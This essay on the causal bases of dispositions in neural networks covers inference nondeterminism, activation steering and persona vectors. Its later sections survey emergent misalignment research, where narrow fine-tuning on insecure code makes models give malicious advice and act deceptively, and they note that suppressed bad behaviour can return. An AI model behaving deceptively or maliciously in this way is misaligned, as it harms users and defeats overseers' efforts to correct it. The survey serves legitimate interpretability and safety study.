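For the input 0, the number inside the brackets is −1, so the output is 0. For the input 1, it is 1, so the output is 3. A second network computes

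g(x) = 1.5·ReLU(4x − 2).

It also gives 0 for the input 0. For the input 1, the unit's activation is 2 instead of 1, but the outer weight is only 1.5, so the output is again 3. f and g give the same output for every input, because doubling the number inside the brackets doubles the activation, and halving the outer weight cancels this out. Any other positive factor would work the same way, so infinitely many sets of weights give exactly these outputs.

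Both networks are disposed to give 3 for the input 1. If this disposition were identical with both the weights of f and the weights of g, the two sets of weights would be the same, and they aren't. Prior and colleagues argued in the same way that fragility can't be identical with both α and β.

In both f and g, the product of the inner and outer weights is 6, and the number subtracted is half the inner weight. This shared pattern explains why the two networks agree everywhere. A follower of Armstrong might also identify the disposition with the pattern, but a network can have the disposition without it. The network h(x) = 3·ReLU(x) also gives 3 for the input 1, although the product of its weights is only 3.

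The three networks also show how little we can tell from outputs. We can't distinguish f from h by testing only the inputs 0 and 1, although for the input 0.5, f gives 0 and h gives 1.5. Even if we could test every possible input, we couldn't distinguish f from g without looking inside them.

*The Identity Theory* proposes the criterion that properties are identical if they make the same causal contributions. By this criterion, being water and being H₂O are the same property, but the weights of f and g are different properties even if f and g always agree, because the weights produce different activations. If we attached an alarm that rang whenever the activation exceeded 1.5, the input 1 would set it off in g but not in f.

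In McKitrick's stricter sense, two properties are distinct only if having one doesn't entail having the other. On paper, a network with the formula and weights of f gives 3 for the input 1 as a matter of arithmetic. Having those weights therefore entails having the disposition, so they aren't a distinct basis in her sense. In a physical copy, certain charges in a chip lead to an output of 3 only because of how the circuits respond to them, which isn't a matter of arithmetic. The physical basis is therefore distinct from the disposition even by her standard, unless properties have their causal powers essentially, as Shoemaker holds.

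We can also construct a case of swamping by adding a second unit to f:

3·ReLU(2x − 1) − 3·ReLU(2x − 1).

The output is now 0 for every input. The first unit still has an activation of 1 for the input 1, but the network is no longer disposed to give 3. This seems to be a basis without its disposition, which would prove that they are different. McKitrick's reply to the 1982 example of swamping works here too. The first unit isn't sufficient for an output of 3 if a second one can cancel it, so the whole basis was the first unit together with the absence of anything that cancels it.

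Suppose that instead of adding the second unit to the network, we run a separate program that subtracts 3·ReLU(2x − 1) from the network's output. The arithmetic is the same, but most people would now say the network still has its disposition and the program masks it. So whether a disposition is gone or only masked can depend on what we count as part of the bearer. In practice, how easily someone could undo the change also matters. A separate program is easy to switch off, but to remove a cancelling unit from a large network, someone first has to find it.

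McKitrick's reply has a consequence for research on larger networks. According to Millière and Buckner, researchers who study mechanisms inside networks look for circuits, subsets of a network causally responsible for its behaviour on some task. Under the 1982 definition, the whole basis is the circuit together with the fact that the rest of the network doesn't cancel its effect. So we can't assume that a circuit would produce the same behaviour in another network.

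### What a model is able to do

People often describe AI models by their abilities, such as adding numbers or writing malicious software. An ability may not be the same kind of thing as a disposition like fragility. In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer start from a distinction between the dispositions of objects and the abilities of agents.

Some philosophers have nevertheless proposed a conditional analysis of models' abilities. It says that a model is able to do a task if and only if there are background conditions in which the following conditional reliably holds across many instances of the task:

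if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at doing the task, then the output succeeds.

For convenience, the proponents say that the model "tries" to do the task when the if-clause is true, without assuming that it has a will. They suggest a test that doesn't require looking inside the model. The output should change when we change something relevant to the task and stay the same when we change something irrelevant. Suppose a model answers 58 when asked for 41 + 17. If it is trying to add, it should answer 59 when we replace 41 with 42, and still answer 58 when we replace "+" with "plus". A model that follows an instruction to answer 58 to everything fails the first part of the test. A model that picks a number between 50 and 60 at random will probably fail the second.

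The proponents identify the model with its weights and architecture, and treat the prompt format and decoding program as background conditions. As a result, a model can have an ability that it doesn't show in most tests. If it fails to add when we ask in one way but succeeds when we ask in another, it was able to add all along. This is reasonable, just as it is reasonable to call a glass fragile when padding keeps it from breaking.

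The analysis also separates what a model can do from what it is disposed to do when asked. The proponents argue that when developers use people's ratings to train a model to refuse harmful requests, the model usually keeps its abilities but becomes less likely to try. Its disposition to write hate speech on request weakens, while the conditional "if it tried, it would succeed" remains true. The ability and the disposition have different stimuli, so it wouldn't be surprising if their causal bases also partly differed.

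But suppose this training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try. We would probably say that it was no longer able to write hate speech, even if it would still succeed if it tried. Conditional analyses of human abilities face a similar problem. One response is to require that the model have some available action that would lead to success, and to treat an action as available to the extent that the model is likely to perform it.

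The causal thesis doesn't settle whether a model really has an ability or only appears to. Ned Block imagined a machine, called Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a huge database. Millière and Buckner point out that language models aren't literally like this, since they produce text that doesn't occur in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But even Blockhead's disposition to give sensible replies has a causal basis, which is the database and the program that searches it. Similarly, if one model answers 58 because it adds and another because it has memorised the answer, both dispositions have a causal basis. To find out which model can add, we need to know what kind of basis each one has.

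### The complete weights as a basis

If a model's weights are fixed, we don't need any research to name a causal basis for any disposition it has to give certain scores. The complete weights, together with the program and hardware that use them, are sufficient for the scores once the prompt arrives, and help to produce those scores. This is true even of undiscovered dispositions. If the model would favour a lie in a situation no tester has thought of, the complete weights are a basis of that disposition too.

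One could object that the complete weights contain parts that do nothing, just as the state of the world before a glass breaks includes the weather on Neptune. When f receives the input 0, its activation is 0, so the output would be 0 even if the outer weight were 300 instead of 3. If every part of a basis has to be operative, we should leave such weights out. But in many large networks, most of the weights used for a given prompt multiply nonzero numbers, so removing the idle weights may still leave billions.

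Citing a model's complete weights as the causal basis of a disposition is uninformative because the same weights are a basis of many other dispositions. They are a basis of the model's tendency to flatter its users and of its tendency to conjugate French verbs correctly. Similarly, the complete arrangement of a glass's atoms is the basis of both its fragility and its transparency, but knowing only that would not help anyone make a tougher glass.

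The complete weights are also not a useful common basis, unlike the feature of a metal that makes it conduct both heat and electricity. We can change some of the weights and affect only some dispositions. If we change the outer weight of f from 3 to 5, its output for the input 1 becomes 5, while its output for the input 0 stays the same.

Giannotti thinks it plausible, but not necessarily true, that artificial dispositions in our world depend on other properties. If a natural disposition could exist without depending on another property, perhaps an artificial one could too. The complete weights therefore provide a basis for the dispositions of networks that people actually build, but this doesn't establish the stronger claim by Prior and colleagues that every possible disposition has a basis.

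Giannotti also thinks "causal base" is an unfortunate label, because a disposition's dependence on its base isn't causal. This is helpful for networks, because training caused the network's dispositions, but the network has them in virtue of its weights. The weights also help cause the network's outputs, so they play both roles that Ferreira Ruiz and Hundertmark require of a causal basis.

Kimpton-Nye (2025), in *Algorithmic AI Consciousness*, argues that the relations between inputs and outputs in an algorithm are dispositions. In his view, a disposition to shatter under stress is the same kind of thing as a disposition to assign a number to the word "cat". This is compatible with the causal thesis, because a basis may itself be dispositional. If we ask for the basis of these dispositions, we reach the charges in the memory chip, and with them the old dispute about whether charge is a bare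 disposition. But we don't need to resolve that dispute to explain a network's outputs.

We can have a model's complete weights and still not know much of what we want to know about it. Chalmers recalls Lewis's problem of working out what a man called Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean from all the physical facts about him. Anyone who has downloaded the weights of a published model is in much the same position. Chalmers adds that knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. We also need to know whether the system represents an earthquake as something that has happened or as something to bring about. The complete weights are a basis of the system's dispositions whichever of these it represents.

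## Measurements of whether identical prompts give identical outputs

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even when its temperature is set to 0 and its weights don't change between requests. At temperature 0, the decoding program always takes the token with the highest score, so the differences don't come from random sampling.

If nothing determined which answer the model gave, it would be like the device with a 0.3 chance of flashing, and its causal basis would explain only the chance of each answer. But the answers might also differ because something other than the prompt changed between requests. Engineers can test this by controlling the other conditions and repeating the request.

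### Adding the same numbers in a different order

Computers round the results of their arithmetic. Many language models run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the first numbers from 1 upwards are 1, 1.0078 and 1.0156. The computer has to round anything in between. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If we start with the two small numbers, we get

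0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043, and 0.0043 + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078.

If we add the 1 earlier, we get

0.0016 + 1 = 1.0016, which rounds to 1, and 1 + 0.0027 = 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same result for these numbers, though other sums still depend on the order.

Such small differences affect the text only when two tokens have almost the same score. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent in one run, so it wrote "know". In another run on the same question, "have" got 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent, so the model wrote "have". These probabilities imply that the two scores differed by about 0.125 in the first run and were almost equal in the second. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the scores were in that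 range, one rounding step would be enough to explain the change.

Each token a model chooses is added to its input, so once two runs of the same prompt differ by one token, they no longer have the same input and can produce very different answers.

### Other people's requests

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that timing does not change the order of additions in language models, although engineers often give that explanation. A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores that work at once, and if each core adds its part to a total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on which core is fastest. According to the paper, a typical forward pass contains no additions of this kind. The lab also multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time.

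According to Thinking Machines Lab, the order of the additions depends mainly on how many requests the server is handling. Servers process requests from different users together in a batch because this is faster. Suppose each request requires adding 100 numbers. With 500 requests, each core can add all 100 numbers for one request at a time. With only one request, most cores would be idle, so the program may split the numbers into five groups of 20, add each group on a different core, and then add the five subtotals. The two methods can round differently, and the user doesn't know which one the server used.

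Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 different answers, and the most common one occurred 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

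Thinking Machines Lab then made the calculations batch-invariant, which means that each request gets the same result whatever else is in the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. This is strong evidence that the batch had caused the variation, because fixing the order of the sums would not remove physical chance in the hardware. The test can't exclude very rare deviations. If one answer in a thousand deviated by chance, the probability of seeing no deviations in 1,000 runs would still be about 0.37.

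In a later, larger test, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, built a batch-invariant system, whose calculations do not depend on the batch, and found no changed tokens in 45,184 comparisons of its outputs on a smaller model. *BlockLock* (2026) leaves the ordinary calculations alone and instead keeps the size and layout of the batch the same in the runs it compares, which also makes a request's output reproducible.

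Xin and colleagues also measured how server load affects answers to ordinary test questions. They gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature 0, sending 8 requests at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. With the standard settings, varying the load changed the text of the answer on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, but it changed the final answer on only 33 and 16. The first model's overall accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancelled out.

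### Other conditions on the server

Two hidden conditions besides batch size can also change how the computer groups its sums. Servers process long prompts in pieces, and they often keep activations from earlier requests to reuse when a new prompt starts with the same words.

In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the special reproducibility modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, under such changes. They ran each mode with two versions of one of its main calculations, giving four set-ups. Three of the four gave identical scores in every comparison for the model Llama-3.1-8B, but all four produced some mismatches in every kind of test for Gemma3-4B. In one set-up, the scores computed while the model was writing an answer matched those recomputed from the same text in only 5 of 384 cases.

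A mismatch here means at least one bit of one score differed, which need not change the chosen token. Qin and colleagues traced some, but not all, of the mismatches to particular choices the programs make. The rest probably have similar causes, since the researchers' own program, which fixes these choices in advance, had no mismatches in 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

Hardware also affects whether identical prompts give identical outputs. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs and batches of 8, 16 or 32, which makes 12 configurations. They repeated this in BF16, FP32 and FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16. The table gives their standard deviations across the 12 configurations for accuracy (in percentage points) and answer length (in tokens) on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult mathematics problems.

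| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP16 | Length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

The first two models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives small differences more time to grow. The effect on accuracy looks large partly because the test is short. One problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points is less than three problems. On MATH500, a larger set of mathematics problems, the first model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 point in BF16, even though the text of its answers to 99.6 per cent of the problems differed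 between configurations.

Using FP32 makes such differences rarer but doesn't eliminate them. On MATH500, the share of problems with differing answers fell to 2.2 per cent according to the paper's main text, or 5.8 per cent according to its appendix. On the hardest set of programming problems, the share was still 24 per cent.

Thinking Machines Lab quotes a sentence from Yuan and colleagues as an example of the mistaken timing explanation. Yuan and colleagues' measurements would come out the same whichever explanation was right, so the mistake doesn't undermine them. But because the measurements compare different configurations, they don't show whether a single unchanged configuration would give different answers to the same prompt.

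### The cost in speed

Servers could avoid most of this variation, but the usual settings are faster. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard settings, 55 seconds with its first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with an improved version.

The slowdown can be greater on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which a server handling ten ordinary requests received one more whose output had to be reproducible. The whole batch had to use the slower calculations, and the number of tokens per second fell by 56 per cent. *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74 per cent and proposes to reduce them by padding every batch to a fixed shape.

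Xin and colleagues reduced the slowdown much further. They noticed that many fast calculations are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the server switches between these calculations as the batch changes. Their system chooses which ones to use in advance. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing reproducible modes. However, they had tuned it for the traffic it would receive. When the traffic was different, it took up to 4.17 times as long as it would have with settings tuned for that traffic.

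### What to include in the stimulus

Xin and colleagues write a model's output as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B),

where x is the prompt and s is the seed for any random draws. M is the model's code and weights, D is the hardware and software it runs on, T is a group of settings that stay fixed during use, and B is the state of the batch, including any stored activations that the server reuses. A system is batch-invariant if changing B never changes y.

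When a user sends the same prompt twice, x stays the same but B may differ. Comparing two requests with different values of B doesn't test whether like conditions lead to like results, so the 80 answers about Feynman are no evidence of physical chance. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that an attacker might use such variation to learn about a provider's hardware, batch size or load, which would be impossible if the variation were pure chance.

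These measurements don't prove that computers are perfectly deterministic. A stray particle can flip a bit in a memory chip, and the timing of other users' requests may be a matter of chance, though that chance would be outside the model. An occasional flipped bit would make the model's dispositions very slightly probabilistic, but they would still have a causal basis, since the repaired version of the 1982 argument doesn't require determinism.

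The measurements do affect how we should describe those dispositions. Given the prompt about Feynman at temperature 0, Qwen3-235B sometimes writes "New York City" at that point, so it isn't quite true that it is disposed to write "Queens" whenever it gets that prompt. If we include the batch size B and the hardware in the stimulus, the model has a surefire disposition to write "Queens" for some values of B and "New York City" for others. On a server with batch-invariant calculations, the stimulus need only include the prompt.

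If we leave B out, we can say that the model has a 0.992 chance of writing "Queens", but this number depends on the traffic during the test, just as a glass's chance of breaking in a kitchen depends on how hard people there tend to knock things. The same weights could give a quite different proportion on a server with different traffic, so we can't treat 0.992 as a property of the weights.

The weights still largely determine the output. At each of the first 102 tokens, they put one candidate far enough ahead to be chosen in all 1,000 runs. At the 103rd, they left "Queens" and "New York City" nearly tied, so rounding could decide between them. The batch affects the output only at such near ties, and only by changing which of the tokens already favoured by the weights is chosen.

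A model that is nearly tied between refusing a request and complying with it might refuse on a quiet server and comply on a busy one. Someone who ran the prompt only once, on a quiet server, would see only the refusal. Repeating the prompt would help only if the conditions on the server also varied.

### Tools and live data

In all these experiments, the researchers gave a model a fixed text and compared what it computed. In a deployed system with tools or a memory, the text can also include search results, the current time or notes about the user. If any of these changes, even a batch-invariant server may give a different answer. Qin and colleagues imitated the traffic that coding agents produce, but only to measure speed.

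We could record every search result and feed the same results back to the model in a second run. This would show whether the model with its decoding program is reproducible, but not how the whole system behaves when the web changes. To make the whole system's disposition surefire, the stimulus would have to include the state of every website and database the system might consult, which nobody could write down in full or repeat.

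Providers of commercial models may also change the model, its instructions or its filters without telling users. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat published studies that had used OpenAI's models. They could run five, and couldn't fully reproduce the results of any. Rounding, changes to the models or gaps in the published descriptions may have contributed, and we can't tell from the failures alone which was responsible.

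## Experiments that alter a model's internals

Users of a commercial model can change the prompt and compare the answers. Researchers who have the model's weights can also keep the prompt fixed and change the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. This lets them look for a more informative causal basis than the complete weights. If changing one internal quantity makes a model stop lying, and changing others doesn't, that quantity probably helps to produce the lies.

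### Changing the activations

A layer often has several thousand activations for each token. Researchers usually change a pattern across all of them, which they call a direction. A direction is a list of numbers, one for each activation.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, (5, 0), and the direction was (0.6, 0.8). To find how much of the direction the activations contain, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results: 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. A researcher could change these activations in several ways:

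- *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction. Adding it twice gives (6.2, 1.6), which contains 5 of the direction instead of 3.
- *Ablation* takes out whatever amount is there. Subtracting the direction three times gives (3.2, −2.4), which contains none of it.
- *Patching* replaces the activations with those the model computed for another prompt.

The rest of the forward pass then runs as usual. A careful researcher repeats the experiment with a random vector of the same size, because any large disturbance might change the model's answer.

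*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz 2025) describes a direction that researchers found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It was strongly active for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and for text about it in many languages, but at most weakly active for similar landmarks. These observations showed only a correlation, but when the researchers amplified the direction, the model brought the bridge into conversations on any topic. For example, it named the bridge when a user asked for the most calorific food at McDonald's.

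The amplified direction was sufficient for this behaviour, given the rest of the model. To find out whether a direction is necessary, we have to remove it and see whether the behaviour stops. A direction can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever p + q is at least 1, and for some dangerous prompt both p and q are 1. If we remove either one, the model still refuses because of the other.

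Steering may also produce activations that no prompt would have produced, much as the diamond ring gave glass C a new scratch. The experiment then shows that the later layers are disposed to turn those activations into, say, a harmful answer, but not that the model is disposed to give harmful answers to its users. For that, the weights must also produce the activations in response to a prompt. Beckmann and Queloz make a related point: a model's activations reveal a feature, but the feature is in the weights, which dispose parts of the model to become active.

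### Causal abstraction

Researchers often want to say what role an internal quantity plays, for example that it records whether two objects are the same. Causal abstraction is an account of when such a claim is true. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task from psychology in which a child sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation is the same in both. The right answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither.

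One algorithm for this task works out B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second pair matches. It answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree. We can compare it with a small network, simplified from theirs, that receives each object as a 0 or a 1 and computes

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

b = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) + ReLU(x₄ − x₃),

output = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

An output of 0 means "yes" and 1 means "no". The quantity a is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and b is defined the same way for the second pair.

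For the inputs 0, 0, 1 and 0, a is 0 and b is 1, so the output is 1, or "no". If we keep these inputs but set a to 1, the output becomes 0, or "yes". The algorithm's answer also changes to "yes" if we change B₁ from "match" to "no match", because B₁ then agrees with B₂.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if they correspond in this way for every intervention we are considering. In symbols, for each intervention i on the network,

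τ(Run(network after i)) = Run(algorithm after ω(i)).

Here τ maps the network's activations to values of the algorithm's variables, and ω maps an intervention on the network to one on the algorithm. In the example, τ maps a = 0 to "the first pair matches", and ω maps "set a to 1" to "set B₁ to 'no match'".

Besides showing that a is operative, this shows how the output depends on a, and so what would happen if a had a different value. Networks that learn a task through training rarely match an algorithm this neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network that had learned this task, no group of units corresponded to the algorithm's variables. The correspondence appeared only when researchers looked at directions across many units.

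### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues looked in 2025 for directions that correspond to traits of character, including malice and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users regardless of the facts. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) uses their method and describes it. The researchers write an instruction that encourages the trait and another that discourages it, and collect the model's answers under each. The persona vector v is the difference between the average activations:

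v = (average with the trait) − (average without the trait).

To steer the model, they add αv to its activations each time it produces a token, where α sets the strength.

Computing the vector establishes only a correlation, since the two sets of answers may also differ in other ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computes a similar difference between good and bad answers, and warns that it may partly reflect their content or style. Steering tests causation. If the model becomes more sycophantic as α increases, the vector is sufficient to produce sycophancy under the tested conditions, but the model might also become sycophantic without it. The correlation alone is enough to detect changes in a model's character after further training, which is another use Chen and colleagues made of persona vectors, according to *The Assistant Axis* (2026).

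In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested whether steering changes what a model does as well as how it talks. They made vectors for traits such as altruism and forgiveness, and had models play standard games from economics. Steering shifted both the models' choices and the reasons they gave, but the two sometimes diverged, so a steered model may talk generously without playing generously. This suggests that "altruistic" covers several dispositions with at least partly different causal bases.

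### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to do one bad thing could make it do many others. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. These were 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws nobody had asked for. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the model then also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

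*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, but 6 per cent on a set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for a course on security. Those models largely lacked the effect. The course version contained nearly the same flawed code as the original insecure examples, so the model must have learned from the apparent purpose of the examples as well as from the code. The experiment shows that the training data caused the new dispositions, but it doesn't identify their basis in the weights.

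Later attempts to reproduce the effect had mixed results. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and found a stronger effect when they trained on bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared secure and insecure code in 12 open models. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became reliably more misaligned from insecure code when the researchers repeated the training with a different random seed. In Nadaf's runs on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time and the course version 4.5 to 8.0 per cent, so the original contrast didn't appear. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to minor features of the training data.

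It is therefore well established that narrow training can have broad effects on some models, but not that it usually does.

### Internal sources of emergent misalignment

If a single change makes a model worse in many ways, the simplest explanation is a common basis. Wang and colleagues looked for one by comparing GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. They picked the 1,000 directions, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had increased most on their test questions. They steered the model with each of these and kept the 10 that controlled misalignment most strongly.

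The most powerful direction is usually active on speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, which is evidence that it is sufficient for misalignment. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment, but this doesn't cleanly test whether the direction is necessary, because a large subtraction could suppress behaviour that has a different source, much as an extra structure can outweigh the effect of a glass's bonding.

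*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar case. After training on risky financial advice, Llama-3.3-70B's misalignment rate rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Steering it with an honesty vector from the original model reduced this to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent, depending on the method. A lack of honesty may have contributed to the misalignment, but the improvement doesn't prove that it did.

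Wang and colleagues' results also count against a single basis for all the bad behaviour. Several of the 10 directions related to sarcasm, and different directions produced different kinds of bad behaviour. The toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) applied the same general approach to four open models. Steering with individual directions raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62 per cent and reduced it almost to normal in misaligned ones.

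Soligo and colleagues proposed in 2025 that models trained on different bad datasets end up with nearly the same misalignment direction. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, report that most of Soligo and colleagues' values were above 0.8. In their own tests on Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those from bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. The directions seem to agree mainly when the datasets have a similar format.

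Other researchers have tested whether a direction is necessary for a behavior by removing it. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) ablated the persona direction of a model trained on bad medical advice. Nadaf instead took a set of directions from a model before any harmful training. The model read the same answers twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once with one that described the speaker as cautious, so the difference in activations couldn't come from the answers' wording. Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, and in another experiment added them to the original model.

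| Study | Change | Misaligned before | Misaligned after | With a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Remove the model's own direction | 4.48% | 1.30% | not given |
| Li and colleagues | Remove the direction from an insecure-code model | 4.48% | 15.28% | not given |
| *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* | Remove the model's own direction | about 21% | about 10% | about 22% |
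| Nadaf | Remove the directions during training | 27.7% | 0% | 27.5% |
| Nadaf | Add the directions to the original model | 0% | up to 45.4% | 0% |

The figures are comparable only within a study, because they depend on the test questions and on how the answers were judged.

Removing a misaligned model's own direction greatly reduced the bad behaviour without eliminating it. When Nadaf removed the directions only after training, misalignment fell by 36 per cent, so these directions account for part of the effect and something else probably accounts for the rest. Removing them during training prevented misalignment completely, but the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice. Nadaf may therefore have stopped it from learning to behave badly at all, rather than from extending the bad behaviour to other subjects. The experiment also used only one model.

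*BLOCK-EM* (2026) gives a clearer reason to doubt that particular directions are necessary for misalignment. Its method discourages a model from using certain directions during training on bad examples. This suppressed misalignment at first, but with longer training it could come back through other directions in the same layer.

A direction found in one model is also a poor guide to another. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares the effect of each direction with the effects of random and otherwise irrelevant ones. Within a single model, the real direction clearly did better than the irrelevant ones in three of four model families, and in the fourth the result depended on the random seed. In all six attempts to use one model's direction on another, one or more irrelevant directions had at least half the effect of the real one.

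Stronger steering doesn't always produce more misalignment either. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), measured misalignment was highest at a moderate steering strength. At higher strengths, the text became so degraded that a lower misalignment score didn't indicate safer behaviour.

Researchers also disagree about why narrow training has broad effects. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn various personas from their original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad examples amplifies the nasty ones. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues found evidence against a simple version of this idea. When they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

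Li and colleagues explain the effect by similarity to the training data. The closer a test prompt was to the training prompts in the original model's activations, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This similarity predicts which prompts will produce misaligned answers, but the correlation doesn't rule out a persona as part of the mechanism. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the competing explanations rest on such different models and data that researchers can't yet test them against one another.

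### Behaviour that training suppresses

Training can stop a behaviour while leaving most of its source in the weights. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example. The researchers trained GPT2-medium, a small model by today's standards, on pairs of texts to prefer the less toxic one. The model stopped producing toxic text, but the capabilities behind it were "not removed, but rather bypassed", and a simple change to the model brought the toxicity back.

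Later work on emergent misalignment is consistent with this. Wang and colleagues retrained a misaligned GPT-4o for 35 steps on either secure code or good health advice. Misalignment fell to 0.1 per cent with secure code and 0.5 per cent with health advice. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely than the other to write insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* also found quick recoveries at first, but traced them largely to differences in the length of the training answers. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

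Nadaf tried to remove the source directly by editing the weights so certain layers could no longer write along the persona directions. The edited model began to misbehave at the same steering strength as the unedited one, and about 97 per cent of the persona pattern re-formed in the space the edit was meant to clear. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes traits for which the usual method yields no persona vector. The researchers could still reach these traits with a vector from a related, fine-tuned version of the model.

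Whether such a model still has the old disposition depends on how the behaviour comes back. If someone has to change the weights or add something to the activations, it is the altered model that has the disposition. The unaltered model has kept only part of the old basis, as toughened glass can keep a scratch without being fragile. But if a prompt alone brings the behaviour back, the model was disposed to misbehave all along, and its testers had not tried the right stimulus. In one of Nadaf's tests, a special prompt made the edited model favour misaligned answers more strongly.

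### Several explanations for the same results

An intervention can succeed without settling which explanation is right. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether research on mechanisms inside networks can single out one explanation. The task with two pairs of objects shows why this is difficult.

Another network could store whether the first pair matches (D₁) and the final answer (D₂). It works out D₂ from all four objects in one step, so no part of it is devoted to the second pair. But we can define a new quantity, "D₁ and D₂ agree", which is true exactly when the second pair matches. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is "no", the second pair can't match. With this definition, the original algorithm is an abstraction of this network too, though some interventions become strange. To change B₁ without changing B₂, we have to alter D₁ and also rewrite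 the rule that produces D₂.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove the much more general result that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network corresponds to any algorithm if we can define quantities in arbitrarily complicated ways. A claim that a network runs a certain algorithm would then be almost uninformative.

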